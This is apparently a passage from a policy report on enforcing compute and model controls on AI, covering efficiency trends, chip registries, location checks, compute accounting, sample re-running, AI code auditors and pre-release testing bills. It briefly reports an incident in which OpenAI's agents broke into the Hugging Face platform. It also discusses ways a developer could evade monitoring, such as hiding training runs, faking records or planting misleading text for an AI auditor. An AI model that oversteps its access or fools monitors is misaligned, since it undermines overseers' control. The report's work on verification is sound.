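F is the compute used in training, k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, the researchers compared models that one developer had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. They treated the improvement that compute couldn't explain as a rise in b. They found that k was about 0.168 and that b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

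e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 10^26 operations today and that this trend continues.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,333 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 222 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 37 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1 |

After five years of this trend, a single chip could do the job in a year. It would draw about as much power as a hair dryer, so nobody would notice it from outside. Refusing to sell new chips would hardly help, because enough old ones would be in circulation. A top gaming card has roughly a sixth of an H100's speed, so after one more year, the machines to watch would include home gaming computers.

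The table includes only gains from better algorithms. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), hardware performance per dollar also improves about 1.3-fold a year, so the computing power still needed after five years would cost a further 3.7 times less. The same paper concludes that the amount of monitored compute must grow over time or be large from the start.

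### Why the trend may not hold

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k from only three families of models, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. The separate estimates of the yearly gain were fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold, and the full range ran from no gain to fiftyfold. The researchers distrusted the twentyfold estimate but had no strong reason to exclude it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an earlier estimate of threefold. After five years at that rate, the capability would still need 33 H100s running for a year, and the number needed would take just over eight years to fall to one.

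A bigger problem is that the calculation applies a single rate at every scale. Ho and colleagues say that gains might be faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, but they lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, one technique cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of four at 10^25. One H100 performs about 10^22 operations in a year, which is nearer the small end, so progress measured at the frontier probably overstates what somebody with one chip would gain.

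One chip also has practical limits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, too little to train a very large model without slow workarounds. The table also leaves out the large amount of compute that developers use on experiments and failed runs before the final run. Leading companies keep many of their best methods secret, so someone with a single chip may be using methods that are years old.

Other things could make the trend faster. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from the output of a stronger model, because their training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model. But someone trying to evade a ban could distill a model that someone else had trained. AI could also speed up the research. It's hard to tell how all this balances out, but the last rows of the table are much less reliable than the first two or three, because they assume the trend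 holds for tiny training runs.

### Strong models below the threshold

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and that some models used well under 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026, in Chinese).

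The worked example may therefore start with too many operations. If the capability needs 3 × 10^25 operations today (an invented figure), it comes within reach of a single chip about eight months sooner.

A rule that applies only above 10^26 operations would have missed most of these models. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left regulators with no leverage over the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, which McCandlish expects to affect his company more than most. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about 15 months of progress.

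David Sacks, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, objects that the lower threshold is about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations he associates with leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's disclosure, unless Sacks meant only the very largest models. His prediction that a bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026) is more plausible, because as computing gets cheaper, more start-ups will be able to afford 10^25 operations, whether or not their models are among the best.

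A regulator could measure the models instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that the measure does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do with checks on how much of the development work AI does.

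Such tests would work on a model however little compute went into it, which matters because some dangerous models may need very little. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it took only about 10^20 operations, which one H100 could do in three days. Similar tools could help somebody design a bioweapon, and no workable compute threshold would catch those tools. But a regulator can test only the models it knows about. To find a secret one, it would have to look for the chips or watch the people.

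### Whether cheaper watching can keep up

How fast N grows depends on how many owners have clusters of each size. Suppose that 100 sites have at least 8,000 H100s, and that the number of sites doubles each time the minimum size halves. Both assumptions are invented. If the threshold falls as fast as efficiency improves, N grows sixfold a year and reaches about 778,000 after five years. At $146,000 per site, the average for a nuclear facility under safeguards, the yearly cost rises from $14.6 million to $114 billion. If half of the $146,000 paid for analysis and AI made that half free, the total would still be $57 billion.

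Small clusters may be rarer than this. If the number of sites grew only with the square root of the efficiency gain, about 2.4-fold a year, there would be 8,800 after five years. Watching them would cost $1.3 billion, still 88 times the starting cost.

Each year, the total cost is multiplied by the growth in N times the fraction of the cost per item that remains. With N growing sixfold a year, the total cost of analysis that gets 40% cheaper every year grows 3.6-fold (6 × 0.6). If the price instead falls tenfold a year, the total shrinks by 40% (6 × 0.1 = 0.6). Site visits don't get cheaper, so their total cost rises sixfold.

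An enforcer with a limited budget would therefore have a strong reason to replace visits with software, such as a program on each machine that reports what the machine is doing. A model can read a year of one person's messages for about three dollars. If reading a year of reports from a home computer cost the same, a government could check every household in America for well under a billion dollars a year, not counting the cost of following up alarms.

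The government could instead leave the threshold where it is. N would then grow only as fast as the number of large clusters, but the rule would cover less and less of what it was meant to prevent.

### Whether a lasting ban means watching everyone

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the source of the $140-a-head monitoring system, describes when it would be necessary to watch everybody. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If no defence worked, a tiny minority who wanted to cause mass destruction could destroy civilisation. The authorities would have to stop almost every attempt, so they would need to see what everyone was doing. Real nuclear bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors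 can watch those materials instead of people.

Bostrom thinks that a general ability to cope with black balls would require worldwide real-time surveillance, perhaps in place before anybody invents one. He doesn't claim that a black ball certainly exists, and he argues that the strength of the case for universal surveillance depends on how likely the hypothesis is. He also discusses the danger of totalitarianism.

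In a long reply to Bostrom, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that this would do more harm than good even if black balls exist. A state that can watch everyone doesn't need to prevent pandemics to stay rich and powerful, he says, and it might even create them. Economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country pays them because they benefit a small, politically active group. He would rather rely on defences such as vaccines and protective equipment. He seems right about incentives but too confident in defences. An attacker may need to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to reach people everywhere, which takes time even after it has been invented.

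Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers, which get new capabilities first, could gain that time by using their lead to build defences before the capabilities spread. A control on chips would then only need to last until the defences were ready. They caution that this may fail where attack is inherently easier than defence, since even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one had designed.

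Opponents of a long pause in AI development apply Bostrom's reasoning to compute. They expect a ban that begins with data centres to spread to small clusters and then home computers. A critic writing in *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* adds that researchers are trying to train models across computers linked by the internet, which would remove the need for a large site. The critic grants that such training would be less efficient, but expects surveillance to become more invasive if it works.

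Anthropic's disclosure has strengthened this worry. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One of these, known as Plan A, would publish improvements in algorithms, on the assumption that every cluster big enough to exploit them would be monitored. If smaller clusters are enough, publishing the improvements helps cheaters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and new methods made training three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations.

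Defenders of controls say watching large clusters and the chip supply chain is enough, at least for some years. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The agreement would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a year, so reaching the training limit on the largest unmonitored cluster allowed would take about five years.

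The next table shows how long it would be before such a cluster could train a dangerous model in a one-year run, depending on how much compute that training takes today.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Needs 10^26 today | Needs 10^28 today |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never |
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
| 6-fold | 3.5 years | 6.0 years |
| 20-fold | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 50-fold | 1.6 years | 2.8 years |

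The critics' case depends on efficiency continuing to improve until small clusters and home computers are enough, but threefold gains a year would get there eventually, even without sixfold gains. The defenders' case depends on the gains being slow enough, or the dangerous capability demanding enough, that the ban ends or the defences are ready first. For a pause of two or three years, most of the entries in the table favour the defenders. For a ban with no end date, the gains would have to stop before they reached hardware that nobody is watching.

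The draft agreement also prohibits research that would make the training of powerful AI more efficient. But people can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, so the enforcer would have to find out what researchers are thinking about and telling each other. There may be tens of thousands of them, few enough for a government to watch at a modest cost. Far fewer people would be watched than under mass surveillance, but it would still be spying in Schneier's sense, and they would be targeted only because they know the subject.

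## Enforcing compute controls step by step

A government that monitors chips has to know where they are and what they are computing. The work starts at the factory, where chips are easy to count, and ends in the data centre, where someone has to check that thousands of machines ran the computations their owner reported.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how one state could check on another that is determined to cheat. It describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle catch a violation on its own: security features built into the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. States could fairly soon start using the layers that rely on people, but the technical ones still need a lot of development.

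The Oxford survey *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly finds that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing if they tried today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The survey makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

Some steps are much closer to ready than others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) estimates how long each would take. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

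| Step | Time needed (Scher and Thiergart) | Readiness (Ansari) |
|---|---|---|
| Register chips | Under 1 year | Near-term |
| Track sales and resale | 1 to 3 years | Near-term; customs data usable now |
| Search for undeclared sites | Under 1 year for satellite images | Power monitoring usable now, for coarse detection |
| Confirm location remotely | 2 to 4 years | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
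| Check what chips compute | 2 to 3 years for devices added to existing chips | Needs research |
| Visit sites | Under 1 year | Usable now |
| Have AI read confidential code | 1 to 4 years | Not among the 20 |

The time estimates assume strong political support, but two years later there is little sign of it. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one leading family of monitoring devices, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware of this general kind.

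### Registering chips at the factory

A registry would give every AI chip an identity when it leaves the factory, and record who owns it and where it is. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so the cost depends more on the number of factories than on the number of chips. If each factory had ten resident inspectors, each costing $200,000 a year with overheads, the total would be at most $40 million a year. Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite, so registration would add about $10 to the cost of a chip that sells for $30,000.

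Perhaps half of the inspectors' work would be comparing records of the silicon wafers that went in, the chips that failed testing and the finished chips that went out. AI could do most of this comparison, but someone would still have to stand at the loading bay to check that no pallets leave uncounted.

A thief can copy a serial number, so the registry needs an identifier that is hard to fake. Ansari discusses using tiny random differences between chips as a fingerprint, but this needs more research. The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Nobody has kept a central record of them, so their owners would have to declare them, and the registry would have to check those declarations against the makers' sales records. New chips would make up most of the world's computing power within a few years, but the old ones could still handle smaller training runs.

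### Following chips through sales and resale

A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company before anyone switches it on. With a registry, each seller would report the new owner and address, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. Baker and colleagues suggest that people who own only a few chips could be exempt.

The cost of this step grows with the number of sales, and most of it comes from reading documents. Suppose there are 100,000 transfers a year, each with 50 pages of invoices, shipping papers and company records. If an analyst spent three hours on each, at the $38 an hour that American banks pay for similar work, the reviews would cost $11.4 million a year. At its July price, GPT-5.6 Luna could read all the documents and write a page about each transfer for about $4,000.

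AI could also compare documents that no analyst would have time to compare. For example, if a company has bought 8,000 H100s, which need about 11 megawatts, and its only known building has a 2-megawatt supply, it either has another building or plans to sell the chips.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who says that most assessments consider the diversion "relatively small and insignificant". The two views are compatible. 140,000 chips would be less than a tenth of the estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s, its leading model, that Nvidia shipped in 2024. But if the smuggled chips were as fast as H100s, they could complete 17 training runs of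 10^26 operations in a year.

Prosecutors have caught only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips that a smuggling network had exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or 4% of the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 alone.

A year later, prosecutors unsealed an indictment connected to the Singapore-based company Megaspeed. They accuse the head of a Chinese electronics company of conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Even if prosecutors win such cases, they rarely get the chips back, so the main benefit of prosecution is deterring other smugglers.

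### Looking for undeclared sites

If chips are missing from the registry, an enforcer can still look for the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart think this is less reliable than tracking the chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and satellite pictures are unlikely to show which ones contain AI chips. It may even be hard to tell a data centre from another industrial building, although the cooling equipment can help identify it. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings might work if the enforcer only cares about sites with more than 50,000 chips.

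Power use also reveals large sites better than small ones. Training the language model BLOOM in 2022 used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to figures Ansari cites. That is 150 kilowatts on average, about as much as 120 American homes use. The 8,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw more than 70 times as much as BLOOM's training did. Other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, can look much like AI training to a power company. Ansari found no published study of how many false alarms a search of power records would raise.

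AI can do nearly all the reading in this step. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, and if a picture of each square kilometre takes 1,000 tokens, Luna could look at all of it for $149,000. But buying detailed pictures of all that land would cost about $1.5 billion, at an assumed price of $10 per square kilometre. An agency would therefore start with free, blurrier images and with power and customs records, and buy detailed pictures only of suspicious places. Customs records can show that a country imports far more chips than its known data centres could use.

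Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement, because a determined state can disguise a building. But disguising one takes builders, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. AI companies also employ many potential witnesses. Not counting outside collaborators, OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Rewards can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Its awards are normally 10 to 30% of the fines that their tips help bring in.

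This source of information may shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering, because a secret project would need fewer people. So although AI makes records easier to read, it could also leave fewer witnesses to report that the records are false.

### Confirming where a chip is

Inspectors can confirm a chip's location by visiting it, but there is a cheaper way. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the time t between sending the number and getting the answer limits how far away the chip can be:

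distance ≤ (speed of light × t) ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A slow answer proves very little, because network delays can make a nearby chip seem distant.

Brass and Aarne, cited by Ansari, estimate that several dozen servers would be enough for a worldwide system and would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The checks are automatic, so AI has almost no labour to replace until a chip fails to respond. This can happen because the chip is broken, in storage or switched off. If 1% of 5 million registered chips were not responding at any time, someone would have to account for 50,000 of them. At $76 each, the lower estimate for a bank's desk investigation, that would cost $3.8 million, far more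 than the servers.

The system also depends on keeping the private key secret, because anyone who extracts it can make another machine respond in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 already has a suitable key, but Scher and Thiergart suspect that it wouldn't withstand an attack by a well-funded state with physical access to the chip. This is one reason they expect location checks to take longer than Ansari does. Ansari argues that imperfect protection is enough if it makes cheating cost more than complying for companies and criminals, and ensures that tampering by states leaves traces for inspectors to find.

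The United States is close to requiring some kind of location check. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. As drafted, it would require a way to track advanced chips through facility inspections, company attestations, or location signals from the chips. By 9 December 2026 it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Another bill in the package would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Neither bill was law yet, and in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from that year's defence bill.

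The Act's value would depend heavily on which method the government accepts. Attestations are cheap, but they still need checking, as does Jensen Huang's own count of Nvidia's chips. Location signals would provide much better evidence.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not discuss whether the technology could prevent smuggling, and smugglers would have no reason to use a tool that is voluntary. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, under which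 an advanced chip would need a valid licence before it could connect.

### Accounting for a site's computing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still need to find out what the chips are being used for. In *compute accounting*, a site declares all the jobs it has run, and inspectors check that those jobs account for nearly all of its chips' capacity. If they do, too little capacity is left for a secret training run.

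Take a site with 10,000 H100s. In a year it has 87.6 million chip-hours available. One method that Baker and colleagues describe converts the declared work into chip-hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. At 40%, an H100 performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. If the site declares jobs totalling 1.1 × 10^26 operations, those jobs account for 76.4 million of its 87.6 million chip-hours. The remaining 11.2 million would be enough for a secret run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the 10^25 threshold Anthropic recommends.

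The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as idle chips or engineers who used the chips inefficiently. Its size also depends on the utilisation that inspectors assume. If they assume 45% instead of 40%, the gap grows from 11.2 million chip-hours to 19.7 million. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming that the site is efficient, so that it can't gain hidden capacity by doing better than the inspectors expect. But this makes an honest site with mediocre engineers look guilty, so they also suggest helping such sites become more efficient.

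Sensors can help, since a busy chip uses more power than an idle one. Inspectors could estimate a site's total operations from its power use:

total operations = ∫ P(t) · e(t) dt

P(t) is the chips' power draw at time t, in watts, and e(t) is the number of operations they perform per joule. The second is hard to estimate because it depends on the type of job and even the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the chips' speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. At the example site, a 1% error could hide about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, more than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow for any training run. Compute accounting with outside sensors therefore works well for ruling out large secret runs but poorly for small ones.

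### Re-running a sample

A site could also declare jobs it never ran to hide the ones it did run. To catch this, inspectors can rerun random segments of the declared work and check whether they get the same results. The site has to save its models' state at regular intervals so inspectors can start from the middle of a job. It also has to hand over a fixed record of its log before it learns which segments they will pick.

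If a share p of the segments are false, one random segment is honest with probability 1 − p. All n segments in a sample are honest with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of picking at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the site with 10,000 chips hides a year-long training run. Each segment is 1,000 chip-hours of work, and re-running a segment costs an assumed $3 per chip-hour.

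| Hidden run | Chips it needs | False share, p | Segments for a 95% chance | Segments for a 99% chance | Cost at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 8,000 | 80% | 2 | 3 | $6,000 |
| 10^25 operations | 800 | 8% | 36 | 56 | $108,000 |
| 10^24 operations | 80 | 0.8% | 373 | 574 | $1.1 million |

Inspectors have to re-run about ten times as many segments to catch a hidden run that is ten times smaller. Dividing the hidden run among several sites makes little difference if inspectors sample them all. If ten such sites each did a tenth of the 10^25 run, only 0.8% of the work declared at each would be false. But by re-running 36 segments at each site, or 360 in total, the inspectors would still have a 94% chance of catching at least one false segment.

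The formula holds only if re-running a false segment always exposes it. If that works only half the time, p is effectively halved, and inspectors need to re-run 74 segments instead of 36 for a 95% chance of catching the 10^25 run. Accurately reported segments can also fail to match, because AI chips don't always give exactly the same result twice. If 1% of them failed, a sample of 373 would produce about four false alarms. Inspectors can avoid this by accepting approximate matches, but a looser test is easier to cheat. Researchers have found ways to fake some of these records, and others have designed extra tests to catch the fakes. Ansari rates the whole approach as needing research.

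Inspectors also need somewhere to re-run the segments. Baker and colleagues propose a *trusted cluster*, a small data centre that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and protect the computers so that they can trust the results. The site's owner controls what leaves the building so that nobody can steal the owner's models. The cluster can be small, since re-running 373 segments would take about 43 chips running for a year.

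Sensors raise a similar problem of trust, because a device that one state installs in another's data centre could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, public design and take apart a random sample of the devices to check that they match it.

A chip that counted its own operations would make much of this unnecessary. But Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler option that could be ready sooner. A site would divide its chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could still process text requests from users, but they couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors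 would check the cables without needing to see any code. The site would lose some legitimate uses, such as serving models that handle a lot of video, and new training methods that need less communication could make the limit ineffective.

### Letting an AI read the code

Re-running a job shows that it happened as the site declared. Someone still has to work out whether the job was allowed, which can mean reading some of a company's or government's most valuable secrets.

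Baker and colleagues compare three ways to check for cheating. Fixed software tests reveal very little to the inspectors, but whoever writes them has to anticipate every form of cheating. Human auditors can follow up on anything odd, but they remember what they read. An AI auditor could follow up too, and the two sides could erase its memory afterwards.

The AI would run in a trusted cluster with no outside connection. It would read the code and logs and could run any test, but it would report only whether the site had complied. A yes-or-no verdict contains one bit, so 500 verdicts contain about 63 bytes, less than a line of text. The parameters of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes, so nobody could steal a model through these verdicts.

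Checking code with AI would also be cheap. A million lines of code come to roughly 10 million tokens, which GPT-5.5 could read for $50 at its July price. A programmer who checked 500 lines an hour at $100 an hour would take 2,000 hours and cost $200,000. Even if the AI had to read the code 100 times, the total would be $5,000.

Both states would have to trust this AI. The inspecting state would worry that the AI might miss a violation because the other side had tampered with it or because the code contained text designed to mislead it. The state under inspection would worry that the AI might leak a secret through its verdicts, or falsely report a violation and give its rival a pretext for sanctions. If either state had built the AI alone, the other would have good reason to distrust it.

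Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides could build such a system together. Each side could also secretly plant violations in test code to measure how many the system catches. Alternatively, each state could supply its own AI, and people could look more closely wherever the two disagree. But two systems can share a weakness, particularly if their developers trained them on similar data.

The secrecy that makes an AI inspector acceptable also makes its verdicts hard to use. A government accused of breaking a treaty will want to see the evidence, and so will any country asked to join sanctions, but releasing it might reveal the secrets the AI was supposed to protect. A "no" from the AI would therefore work better as grounds for a human inspection than as proof of a violation. AI agents have become much better at long software tasks since Baker and colleagues wrote, so trust in them is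 probably now a bigger obstacle than their skill.

### What human inspectors would still do

Inspectors have to visit sites because all the other evidence depends on physical facts, such as whether the chips match the registry, whether the sensors' seals are intact and whether any power cable bypasses the meter. Inspectors can spot hidden rooms more easily while a building is under construction. Ansari considers inspections usable now, and Scher and Thiergart think inspections can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

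The cost of inspections depends mostly on the number of visits and how far inspectors travel. AI could review the camera footage between visits, suggest which sites to visit and draft the reports, but it couldn't make a site's owner let inspectors in.

Inspectors could also interview staff in private. Baker and colleagues suggest regularly sending employees to an office the inspectors control, each for the same length of time, so that the employer can't tell who reported something. AI could compare their answers with the site's records, but an employee who is risking a career, or worse, may only be willing to talk to a person.

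### A yearly bill for 500 sites

Suppose a regime covers 500 declared sites with 10,000 chips each, or 5 million chips, and aims for a 95% chance of catching a hidden run of 10^25 operations. The cost estimate below uses the figures from the earlier steps, the IAEA's average of about $63,000 per inspection, and several invented figures. It assumes that without AI, each site needs five specialists, at $200,000 each, to read its code, logs and sensor data. With AI, it assumes each site needs half of one specialist's time and $25,000 of tokens, enough for 5 billion input tokens from GPT-5.5.

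| Yearly cost in millions of dollars | Without AI | With AI | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | 40 | 20 | Ten inspectors at each of 20 factories, or five with AI |
| Tracking sales | 13 | 2 | Reading papers for 100,000 transfers, investigating 2% at $817 each |
| Finding undeclared sites | 43 | 25 | $20 million of images, 100 analysts (ten with AI), 50 visits |
| Confirming location | 5 | 1 | Servers, and desk work on silent chips (AI clears 90%) |
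| Sensors | 50 | 50 | One $400 device for every eight chips, replaced every five years |
| Re-running samples | 54 | 54 | 36 segments per site |
| Reading code, logs and sensor data | 500 | 63 | Specialists and tokens |
| Visiting declared sites | 126 | 126 | Four visits per site |
| **Total** | **831** | **341** | |

AI cuts the cost by 59%, from about $1.7 million per site to $680,000. Nearly all of the saving comes from needing 250 specialists instead of 2,500. Needing fewer specialists could matter more than the money, because few people have the right skills and most of them already work for AI companies. But the number of specialists per site is a guess. If two per site were enough without AI, the total cost without AI would be $531 million, and AI would save only 36%.

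The size of the run an enforcer wants to catch affects the cost as much as the technology does. Catching a hidden run of 10^24 operations would take 373 segments per site instead of 36, which would add about $506 million a year, slightly more than AI saves. An enforcer that has to lower its threshold as algorithms improve could therefore lose the whole saving. Shorter segments would make re-running cheaper, but sites would have to store their models' state more often.

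Visits, sensors and re-running make up two thirds of the bill when AI is used, and cheaper tokens would not reduce these costs. This money pays for access to the sites and for hardware that both sides can trust. The hardware could cost far more than the table allows if outside sensors proved inadequate and the chips had to be replaced with more secure ones. Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million new H100s would cost $120 billion, which is about 350 times the yearly bill.

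The costs in the table do not include the difficulty of getting political consent. A government may refuse to admit inspectors to a data centre that also does military work, so Scher and Thiergart advise building AI data centres away from military sites. Some technical controls would be even harder for governments to accept. Ansari expects many countries to reject chips that a foreign authority could switch off remotely, since such chips would give the few states that control chip production power over everyone else's computers. If a state withdraws its consent, inspectors lose access to its sites and have to rely on satellite images, trade records and whatever people inside the country are willing to tell them.

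## Enforcing controls on models

Checks on data centres can show how much computing a developer used to train a model, but not what the finished model can do or what people do with it. To control those, an enforcer can test the model before release, screen customers' requests, and monitor the developer's own AI agents. Screening has become very cheap, while testing still takes experts who are hard to find. All of this gets much harder once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download.

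### Approval before release

Three bills before Congress or in draft would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues explain how the bills differ.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
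| What a developer needs before release | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Approval | To meet the government's safety standards |

The number of things to check, N, is small for models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Suppose, using made-up figures, that each releases ten models a year and that ten specialists spend a month testing each model. That would take about 42 full-time specialists and cost $8.3 million a year at $200,000 each, the rate used earlier for data centres. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

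So the government could easily afford the testing, but it might struggle to find enough testers. The institute warned about a similar plan that an approval rule is effective only to the extent that the testing centre can keep up with every release. Rivals also tend to release models close together. If all five laboratories released models in the same month, the centre would need 50 testers at once, and a centre with 42 would have to delay a release or test less thoroughly.

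The number of specialists needed also depends on what counts as a release. The SAFE AI Act draft would require testing before a company uses a model internally, and companies have more internal models than public ones. If each laboratory had 50 versions to test instead of ten, the same method would take more than 200 specialists.

Supporters of independent verifiers think these verifiers can adapt faster than the government. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers would work better than fixed rules, which the technology soon outpaces. The Institute for Security and Technology argues instead that, with only about five laboratories to check, the government could do the job faster and more independently. The institute seems right for now, particularly if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, because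 a verifier with five possible customers would lose a fifth of its market by upsetting one of them.

Liability could reduce how much testing the government has to do. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, giving them a reason to pay for their own checks. Civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model would strengthen that incentive, according to Rep. Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

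None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer might therefore have to send several governments different reports on the same model. AI could write most of these reports cheaply, but each government would still need somebody to act on them.

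Most of the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect only after 18 months, though the power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a developer could match today's models after 18 months with about a fifteenth of the compute (6^1.5 ≈ 15), and the five laboratories might have many more competitors by then.

### Evaluators inside the companies

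Some companies have given outside evaluators access without a law requiring it. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

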